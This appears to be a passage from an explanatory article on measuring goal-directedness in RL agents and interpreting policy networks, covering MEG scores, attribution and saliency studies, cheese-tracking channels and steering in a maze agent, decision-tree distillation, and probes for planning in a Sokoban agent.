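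Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, showed that uneven performance is unavoidable, because small weaknesses multiply over a long goal. For example, if an agent has 99% of the best possible chance on one step, it has less than 1% of the best possible chance on a goal that repeats the step 500 times. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is δ, the error is at most

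1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

At a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 1%, this guarantees an error of at most 0.007 for the slippery floor, compared with 0.065 from the earlier theorem.

To certify a transition in this way, however, a tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method can find the parts of the world that an agent understands, but it doesn't recover the agent's mistaken beliefs about the rest. Lu and colleagues also proved that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, an observer can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at uncertified ones.

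*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the world. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent can get at least half the best possible chance of success by tossing a coin between the two sides of a bet, which reveals nothing about its world model. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also showed that much simpler bets are enough, and that the error then falls faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

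The extension to partly hidden worlds requires goals about the true state of the world, which limits its usefulness. If the goals were only about what the agent sees, an agent that sees nothing could do perfectly well at them without knowing anything about the world. More generally, these theorems prove that a policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

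### Why both results can be true

Richens and colleagues change the goal within a fixed environment, whereas the medical AI pursues the same goal in a new environment. If we offered the medical AI bets on its training patients, its choices would reveal how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and health. Models A and B give the same frequencies, so these bets could not distinguish between them. We would have to include the new situation in the test, either by offering bets on patients who take the second drug or by letting the AI set blood pressure itself.

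Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If blood pressure and health change together, an agent can predict both without knowing whether one causes the other. But it needs to know this to predict what happens when a drug acts directly on one of them.

Neither result identifies an unknown goal. The observer in the medical example knows what the AI maximises, or at least something closely related to it, and the observer who offers bets chooses the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a goal, subject to the ambiguities of reward, but it normally assumes that the agent understands its environment. If an observer knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs, different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. For example, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or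 it may think that the cheese is at the other end.

### Scoring goal-directedness

A more modest aim is to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a proposed goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which assuming the goal improves predictions of the agent's actions, compared with guessing at random:

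MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/k)]

Here k is the number of available actions, and the average is over the agent's own episodes. π_β is the maximum-entropy policy for the proposed goal, and β sets how reliably it chooses better actions. When β is 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the best policy. Because the formula uses whichever β predicts best, an agent can make mistakes and still count as goal-directed.

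In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Let the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. Then π_β goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is log 2. This is the best fit, and the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

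Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Overestimating the first mouse's reliability would lower its score. If π_β went to the cheese 90% of the time, for example, the result would be only 0.15, because π_β would give too little probability to the mouse's moves away from the cheese.

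Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. Reversing their signs doesn't either, because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. If the goal is unknown, a program can search through many reward functions and report the highest score it finds.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left to the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it upward. They began with policies that acted at random between 10% and 90% of the time. As the randomness increased, the scores fell toward zero, both for the true reward and for the best reward function the search could find.

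Next they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to up to four, and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to reach it. The score from the search stayed high because the search found a narrower goal than the true reward. The best policy heads for the nearest target squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicts its moves better.

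MEG also can't distinguish between goals that predict the same behavior. In training, the two nine-square networks make identical moves, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" score equally well for both. MEG can similarly fail to distinguish an end from the means to it. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week.

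The score also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. They treat a high score as evidence about behaviour in the situations tested, and warn that a low score may mean the observer measured the wrong thing.

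### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. On Dennett's view, several accounts of an agent's goals may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A score therefore describes how well a model fits the agent, not a property of the agent alone. This describes MEG fairly, but the scores aren't arbitrary. Once an observer has chosen the goal, actions and situations, anyone who calculates the mouse's score will get 0.19.

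Rajcic and Søgaard's first example is a maze without any cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. They conclude that the definition counts any agent as pursuing any goal it can't affect. But the formula gives every mouse a score of 0, because π_β is random for every β when no action affects the reward. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That seems harmless if the score measures evidence, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. An experimenter can get that evidence by adding cheese.

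If the mouse wrongly believes that there is cheese, it may search every corner and still score 0, because MEG compares its moves with what would work in the real maze. A fairer test would use the maze as the mouse understands it. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, by decoding a rough map of its grid world from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches may be luck, since an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good. Still, the result suggests that the model was pursuing the target and that many of its failures came from misunderstanding the grid.

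Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely an observer should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. Experimenters can test some of these descriptions by swapping the cheese for something else, much as Langosco and colleagues did when they offered their agent a yellow gem or a red line. In a similar test by Arghal and colleagues, the model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its target, so "it heads for the target" described its behavior well. That description fit less well when they removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it.

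If two descriptions of an agent's goal imply different actions in some situation, an experiment could in principle distinguish them, but someone has to think of it first. The narrow goal in CliffWorld shows that a high score can't replace such experiments. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust very precise claims about goals, but it doesn't show that all claims about goals are a matter of opinion.

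Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations that include other agents. Simulations would add evidence, especially about social behaviour, which MEG's one-agent model handles badly. But the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved apply to predicting what the agent will do outside the simulation.

For their last argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and tested whether a second classifier could identify the task from a network's raw weights. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

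However, the weights must contain the information, since they determine everything that the network does. Anyone could identify the task by running the network on examples of both tasks and checking which ones it gets right. Symmetries among the weights may explain why the classifiers failed to extract this information. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by w and then by v. Weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as −2 and −3, because both pairs multiply the input by 6. If the other task requires multiplying by −6, then 2 and −3 work, and so do −2 and 3. A linear classifier, which relies on a weighted sum of w and v, cannot separate the first two pairs from the last two, although the product of w and v does.

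Larger networks have many more symmetries. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to reorder ten middle units, along with their weights, without changing what the network does. A non-linear classifier could in principle learn to ignore the order, but 1,000 examples may be too few.

This explanation requires the networks to have a middle layer, and Rajcic and Søgaard give few details of the networks' design. Without a middle layer, the weights would point roughly in the direction that separates the two classes, and a linear classifier should have been able to identify the task from them unless that direction was much the same for both tasks. The experiment also bears only indirectly on goals, because its networks sorted points into classes and did not act in any environment. Researchers who look for goals inside agents more often study activations, which they can compare across many situations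 in a single network.

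## Looking inside policy networks for a representation of the goal

Anyone with a copy of a policy network can inspect all its weights, but they are much harder to interpret than Shannon's chess formula. Researchers have therefore developed ways to test what the numbers inside a network do. They have tried these methods mostly on agents that play simple games, where they can easily move the goal and see what changes.

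### Why weights do not read like code

The hand-built mouse network is readable because each of its units does one job. One unit counts how many rows the cheese lies above the mouse (call this u), and another counts how many columns it lies to the right (r). Suppose we replace these two units with units A and B:

A = u + r

B = u + 2r

The last layer can still compute u and r, because u = 2A − B and r = B − A. The score for "up" becomes 2A − B, and the score for "right", which used to be half of r, becomes (B − A)/2. At the start square, A is 4 and B is 6, so the scores are 2 and 1, as before. The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one whenever the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its left, which is always the case in training.

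Both units now affect both moves, and neither has a simple description. The two networks earn the same return, so the reward doesn't favour the one whose units are easier to describe.

A single feature in a trained network can respond to more than one thing. In an agent for the platform game CoinRun, researchers found a feature that responded both to coins and to a small square in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's speed. A single job can also be spread across many units. In a maze agent, for example, 11 groups of units all track the cheese. The units aren't labeled, so researchers have to guess what each one does and then test the guess.

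### Attribution in a platform game

Attribution divides one of the network's outputs among the activations or inputs that produced it. In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies each activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. For the "up" score in the mixed network, A contributes 2 × 4 = 8 and B contributes −1 × 6 = −6, and these contributions add up to the score of 2.

This version fails when an activation's effect levels off. Suppose an output rises with an activation until both reach 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 5, the rate of change is 0, so the activation gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the activation were 0. Integrated gradients raises all the activations from 0 to their actual values in small steps and adds up the changes in output due to each one, which gives this activation its full credit of 1.

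In 2020, a team at OpenAI studied an agent they had trained with PPO on CoinRun. In this game, the agent's value output estimates the chance of finishing the level. The team used integrated gradients to divide that output among the activations in the third of five convolutional layers. They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and checked which parts of the screen activated each group most. Some groups responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

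The team could then explain particular mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one of these failures, a passing enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the network had no memory of it. In another episode, the value output jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown curve in the background looked like a coin.

To test their labels, the team edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature. They ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and counted the share of levels that the agent lost to each kind of obstacle:

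| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mostly affected the intended obstacle. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the 0.97%.) But when the team made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The agent without the buzzsaw feature did much better than that, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the team had not found.

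Attributions can also have misleading signs. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end of a level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together. A network might add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total, but the second gives the wall a negative attribution even though it appears when the value should rise. The mouse network's unit B has the same problem, since it contributes −6 to the "up" score even though B increases as the cheese moves up.

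Nor does a positive attribution for coins show that the agent is trying to reach them, because the value output doesn't choose the actions.

The OpenAI team also found that readable features depended on varied training. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged whether each of eight features made sense. On average, the judges accepted 20% of the features in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. An agent trained on few levels could memorise how long each one lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. However, the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and the team called the general link between variety and readability "highly unproven".

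### Saliency maps and untested stories

A saliency map applies attribution to the image the agent sees. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this for every patch. The patches whose blurring changes the output most show up as bright regions.

It is easy to invent stories about what an agent is thinking from the bright regions of a saliency map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. One paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver and misunderstood it as an enemy, which is hard to test without defining "misunderstood" for a network.

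Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on versions of Atari games that let them change the state of the game directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and good players open a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. The tunnel is often bright on saliency maps, and one explanation is that the agent aims for it. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers shifted and mirrored the bricks, the tunnel's brightness depended on its position on the screen.

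In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly differed between them. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it. The third claim, which the researchers had formed by watching the game, was that enemies become brighter as they approach. Measurements showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer did not make them brighter.

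One problem is that blurring a patch creates an image the game would never produce, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it behaves in normal play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, then changing the game to test them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures patterns of attention more systematically, across training. These measurements can show when an agent begins to respond to something, but explaining why still requires an experiment.

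### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property of the world from a network's activations. Researchers run the network in many situations, record the activations and the property, fit a weighted sum of the activations to the property, and test it on new situations. In the mixed mouse network, a probe could recover the number of rows to the cheese exactly, as 2A − B.

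*From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that probes could clearly read the agent's location and its angle to the goal from a transformer, the type of network used in language models. This transformer learned each new task from a record of experience in its input, without changing its weights. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to look for a driving policy's plans and its predictions about nearby vehicles.

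An accurate probe shows that the network holds the information in a form that later layers could easily use, but not that they do use it. Suppose we add another unit to the mouse network that records the cheese's column, but give it no weight in any score. A probe would read the column perfectly, though deleting the unit would not change any score. A probe can also learn a stand-in for its target. If the cheese is always near the top right corner in the probe's data, the probe may only be locating the corner. And if a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

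To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations. The table shows some ways of doing this to the mixed mouse network at the start square:

| Method | A | B | Score for "up" | Score for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| ablation of A | 0 | 6 | −6 | 3 |
| ablation of B | 4 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| patching, from a world with the cheese at the bottom right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
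| steering, by adding 2 to both | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Ablation means setting activations to zero, or sometimes to their average. Units A and B both carry information about both directions, but the mouse goes right without A and up without B, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that A is the "up" unit and B is the "right" unit. The ablation only shows that the scores depend on each unit. It also creates activations that never occur naturally, because B is never smaller than A in any real world. Ablation can also miss an important unit when others supply the same information, as the network's other ways of detecting buzzsaws did.

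Activation patching replaces a network's activations on one input with those from another. In this example, the patch makes the mouse go right, as it would if the cheese were at the bottom right. Because the two worlds differ only in the cheese's position, this shows that A and B carry that position to the output. In larger networks, the two inputs usually differ in other ways too, so researchers need a control in which the cheese stays in the same place and everything else changes.

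Steering means adding something to a network's activations while it runs. Here we took the activations with the cheese at the top right (4 and 6), subtracted those with the cheese at the bottom right (2 and 4), and added the difference. This raised the "up" score without affecting the "right" score. Success shows that later layers respond predictably to the change, but the network may never make such a change on its own. For example, values of 6 and 8 would mean that the cheese is four rows up in a grid with three rows. A large enough change can also alter behaviour simply by disrupting the network.

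### A maze agent with two goals

Mini and colleagues used several of these methods in what they believe was the first study to locate a goal representation inside a trained policy network. They studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with the cheese always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The policy has 3.5 million weights and takes a 64 by 64 pixel image of the maze as input.

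They began with the agent's behaviour. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct path between any two squares. The path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner start out together, then split at what the researchers call the decision square. In about 5,000 mazes with such a split, someone who always predicted that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three features of the maze:

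- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each of these increased. The distance to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

The straight-line distance from the decision square surprisingly helps predict the agent's behavior even once we know the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close in the image. The evidence is thin, because leaving this feature out lowered accuracy only to 81.7%, and they are more confident that the number of steps influences the agent than that the straight-line distance does. Even with all three features, the model was wrong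 in more than one maze in six.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. In 11 of the channels, the high activations followed the cheese as it moved. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that Mini and colleagues found these channels by looking at them, without linear probes.

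To test whether the network used the channels, the researchers replaced the activations in all 11 with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both, it changed in 11%. The difference is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location to the output. The 11% suggests that they also carry other information, since it should otherwise have been close to zero.

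The researchers also measured how much patching changed the action probabilities on average, over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| the 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

About 70% of the effect of patching the cheese-tracking channels remained when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese, and suggest that they may have picked channels that have large effects in general. Still, moving the cheese increased the effect only for the channels that were supposed to track it.

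### Redirecting the agent by hand

Since each channel is a map, the researchers could try to mark a false cheese location on one. They set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. In many mazes, the agent then walked past the real cheese to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

To measure how reliably these edits steered the agent, the researchers removed the cheese and tried to steer the agent to every square in turn. For each square, they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are probabilities for a single step, so at 0.7 the agent has only about a 3% chance of following a ten-step path without a wrong move or a pause, although it may still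 get there eventually.

The edits made the agent more likely to go to most squares, but it was still less likely to go to squares far from the route between the bottom left and the top right than to squares near it. When the researchers patched in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still usually went to the top right corner. The unedited agent also tends to ignore cheese far from that corner.

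Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits (groups of connected units that work together) that they did not find. This seems likely, given that the CoinRun agent kept detecting buzzsaws after the edit. But raising a single activation also only crudely imitates the effect of real cheese on the same 11 channels, which could explain some of the difference.

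### Steering toward the corner and away from the cheese

The researchers also built steering vectors that covered the whole layer. For the "cheese vector", they recorded the activations at the start of a maze, removed the cheese, recorded them again and took the difference. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did not change that likelihood.

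In several mazes, subtracting the vector changed the agent's behaviour just as hiding the cheese did, though in at least one it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the original maze. This suggests that the vector encodes something like "there is cheese here", and that subtracting it stops the agent from detecting the cheese rather than weakening its general tendency to seek cheese.

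To compute the "top-right vector", the researchers changed a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the changed one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. If the network had a single adjustable quantity controlling the pursuit of each goal, adding and subtracting each vector should have had opposite effects.

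The 11 channels meet both conditions for a goal representation, because they encode a target and altering them changes where the agent goes. However, they encode only the location of the cheese, and an agent trained to avoid cheese would need similar channels. The tendency to approach the cheese must come from how later layers use the channels, and Mini and colleagues did not trace those layers. They also did not identify channels representing the corner, or explain how the network selects a destination when the two conflict.

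### Later studies of game agents

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same kind of maze agent using saliency maps and pictures of its activations. The first layer responded to walls, paths and corners, but its activations did not stand out at the mouse or the cheese. In one maze, the agent moved away from the cheese toward the top right corner, and they wondered whether it was treating the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should turn back toward the cheese. But when they started the mouse there, the agent gave the move toward the cheese a probability of less than 10%. A single maze is weak evidence, but Atrey and colleagues had found that most papers lacked this kind of check.

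Other researchers have studied different questions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and then checks whether what the probes find affects the agent's choices. It looks for the agent's plans for reaching a goal and takes the goal itself as given. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* studies a model-based agent and finds that small circuits are enough to store its memories and control its goal-directed behaviour. Finding such a circuit makes it easier to search for a goal, but researchers still have to work out which goal the circuit directs the agent towards.

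Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty for weights that connect distant parts of the network. In a small grid world, the policy network developed two parallel modules, one for movement along each axis. The resulting network is more like the tidy mouse network, which has separate units for rows and columns, than the version with A and B.

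### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, distinguishes surrogates, which are readable copies of an unreadable policy, from policies that are readable from the start. Half of the surrogates in the survey are decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the observation, such as whether the cheese is above the mouse, and each series ends at a leaf that specifies an action.

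To make the copy, researchers run the network for many episodes, record its observations and actions, and fit a tree to these records. They may measure the copy's fidelity, which is the share of new observations on which the tree and the network choose the same action. The tree's small mistakes can lead it into situations that the network never reached, so the method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also records what the network would do in those situations.

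The copies can lose a lot of performance on harder tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are the average rewards for five of them:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (swim forward) | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
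| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |

The trees lost 44% of the reward on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d, probably because 1,024 leaves were too few. On LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network it was copying. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted, learning quirks of its training that did not help elsewhere. The difference in performance means that the tree is not an accurate description of the network.

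A tree with 1,024 leaves is also hard to read, and some copies are larger. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 questions when any path through it is limited to 15, and about 4,200 when the limit is 20. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) tests much smaller trees, with 4 to 128 nodes, to see how much performance depends on size.

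Ringer and Tokic shrink their trees by cutting the branches that the policy uses least. After each round of cuts, they run the tree again and undo any cuts that lower the reward too much. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 32 leaves earned 78% of the network's reward, compared with 90% for the full tree, though results varied widely from run to run.

This procedure checks the tree's reward but not whether the tree still acts as the network does, so it accepts a cut that changes the tree's behavior as long as the reward stays high. It also starts by cutting the branches for unusual situations, where an agent pursuing the cheese would act differently from one pursuing the corner.

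Some losses are avoidable in principle. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) proves that every maze has an optimal policy that fits in a small decision tree. In a two-dimensional maze, the tree's depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. But the proof covers optimal policies for a single known maze, so it wouldn't help to describe the agent that Mini and colleagues studied, which handles thousands of mazes and sometimes goes to the wrong place.

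### Are the copy's reasons the network's?

For agents that see images, a tree may be no easier to understand than the network. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to compress each Atari screen into 16 numbers, then fits trees and simpler formulas to those numbers. Trees generally imitated the agents best, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a similar method, and one of its rules for Ms. Pac-Man checks whether "Feature_4" is at most 2304.729. Someone would have to inspect the compressing network to find out what Feature_4 represents.

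High fidelity can also be too easy to achieve. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues recorded took the same action every time, so a copy could have matched it perfectly without using the screen as input.

Even a readable copy that performs well may misrepresent how the original policy makes decisions. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, trained an agent to trade a financial asset and copied it into a linear policy, which bases its choice on weighted sums of the inputs. Their method rewards the copy for matching the original's action probabilities and for choosing actions with a high advantage, so that it concentrates on the decisions that affect profit most. The copy learned to buy when the volume of offers to buy at the best price exceeded the volume of offers to sell, and to bet on a fall when the reverse was true.

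Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned this rule. But the agent, which used collections of decision trees instead of a neural network, gave substantial weight to most of its many inputs. Part of the copy's training also rewarded it for profitable choices, not for resembling the agent. The copy shows that a simple rule can make a reasonable profit in their test, which had no trading costs, but not that the agent was following that rule.

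In the nine-square world, a tree can match a network's actions for very different reasons. Suppose we fit a tree to records of the original mouse network's training episodes, in which the mouse heads for the cheese. The cheese inputs never change in those records, so the tree can use only the mouse's position to choose actions. Like the twin network that ignored the cheese, it can match the original on every training episode. It would then have perfect fidelity, but its explanation of the mouse's behaviour would leave out the cheese.

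Records from worlds with the cheese in other places would correct this tree. A copy's fidelity is evidence that it shares the network's reasons only in the kinds of situations where someone has compared the two. Researchers who make copies usually collect their records from the agent's ordinary episodes, which are the least likely to reveal a wrong goal.

### Building part of the policy from rules

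If people write the rules that the agent really uses, they don't have to wonder whether a copy is faithful. The difficulty is that rules for individual moves quickly become complicated. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, avoid this by writing rules only for the larger decisions. Their system, NEXUS, trains a separate neural network for each of several skills, and a short program chooses which skill to use at every step. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, the program works like this:

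1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, go to the surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight it.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The NEXUS program checks about three conditions per decision, compared with about 24 for an earlier system that needed 16 rules to choose individual actions in the same game.

These rules did not reduce performance in Seaquest, where NEXUS earned more reward and rescued more divers than ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents. The versions with rules improved when the researchers removed all the enemies from the game. But in Kangaroo, another Atari game, removing the threats made the version with fixed rules do worse. NEXUS also needs more help than an ordinary agent. The researchers gave it the positions of objects directly and used a language model to draft the rules and the skills' rewards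 from the game's manual. People then checked and corrected these drafts.

In another version of NEXUS, the rules allow several skills at once and a learned network picks the one with the highest estimated return. This version handles ambiguous situations better, such as when a diver and an enemy are both nearby, but the rules explain only why some skills were ruled out.

When the fixed rules send the submarine to the surface, anyone can read the real reason in the program. Emunds and colleagues say their claims cover why the system selects a skill and what they trained the skill to do, but not how the skill does it. A skill may also pursue something other than what it was trained to do. The network for rescuing divers could have learned to head for a part of the screen where divers usually appear, just as the maze agent learned to head for the corner. Researchers would have to move the divers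 or examine that network's activations to find out.

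## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Suppose a wall stands between the mouse and the cheese, and the only way round it starts with a step away from the cheese. A mouse controlled by the hand-built network would keep walking into the wall, because the network's scores depend only on where the cheese lies. A larger network could learn to move the mouse back whenever a wall is in that position, but that would still be a stored reaction to a familiar pattern. A mouse that plans would compare possible routes before moving, find one that ends at the cheese and take the first step along it.

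A mouse that only reacts will probably get stuck when the walls form a pattern that training did not cover, while one that plans can reach the cheese by a route it has never taken. The planning mouse's target is therefore a better guide to where it will end up than its past routes are. Planning also makes a wrong goal more serious, because the mouse will be good at reaching that too.

Shannon's chess program plans because he wrote a search into it, but a model-free agent has no search written into it. Good play can't prove that the agent learned to search during training, since a large enough collection of reactions might play just as well. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, therefore looks for planning inside a network. It defines an agent as planning if the agent forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them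 by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition does not require an explicit model of the world.

### An agent that pushes boxes

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The agent cannot pull, so if it pushes a box into a corner without a target, the box is stuck and the level becomes unsolvable. A player who thinks only about the next move will often make a level unsolvable without noticing.

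The agent's network follows a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. These numbers carry over from one step to the next, which gives the network a memory. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick.

Agents of this design behave as though they plan. They solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which gives the network more time to compute before its first move. But extra computation might also help a network that has only learned complicated reactions.

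### Three tests for a plan

Bush and colleagues first tested whether they could predict what the agent would do later in the episode from its activations. They trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both probes could also predict "never". Each probe's input was only the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

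The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so they were decoding something the network had computed. Giving them the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square.

Taken together, the predictions for all the squares mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network began with a short route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one, or changed which target a box would go to.

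These were selected examples, so the researchers also measured the effect of extra time. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plans that the probes decoded matched the agent's later behaviour more closely. A search that improves its plan step by step would produce this result, but so would a network that gradually settled on a plan without improving it.

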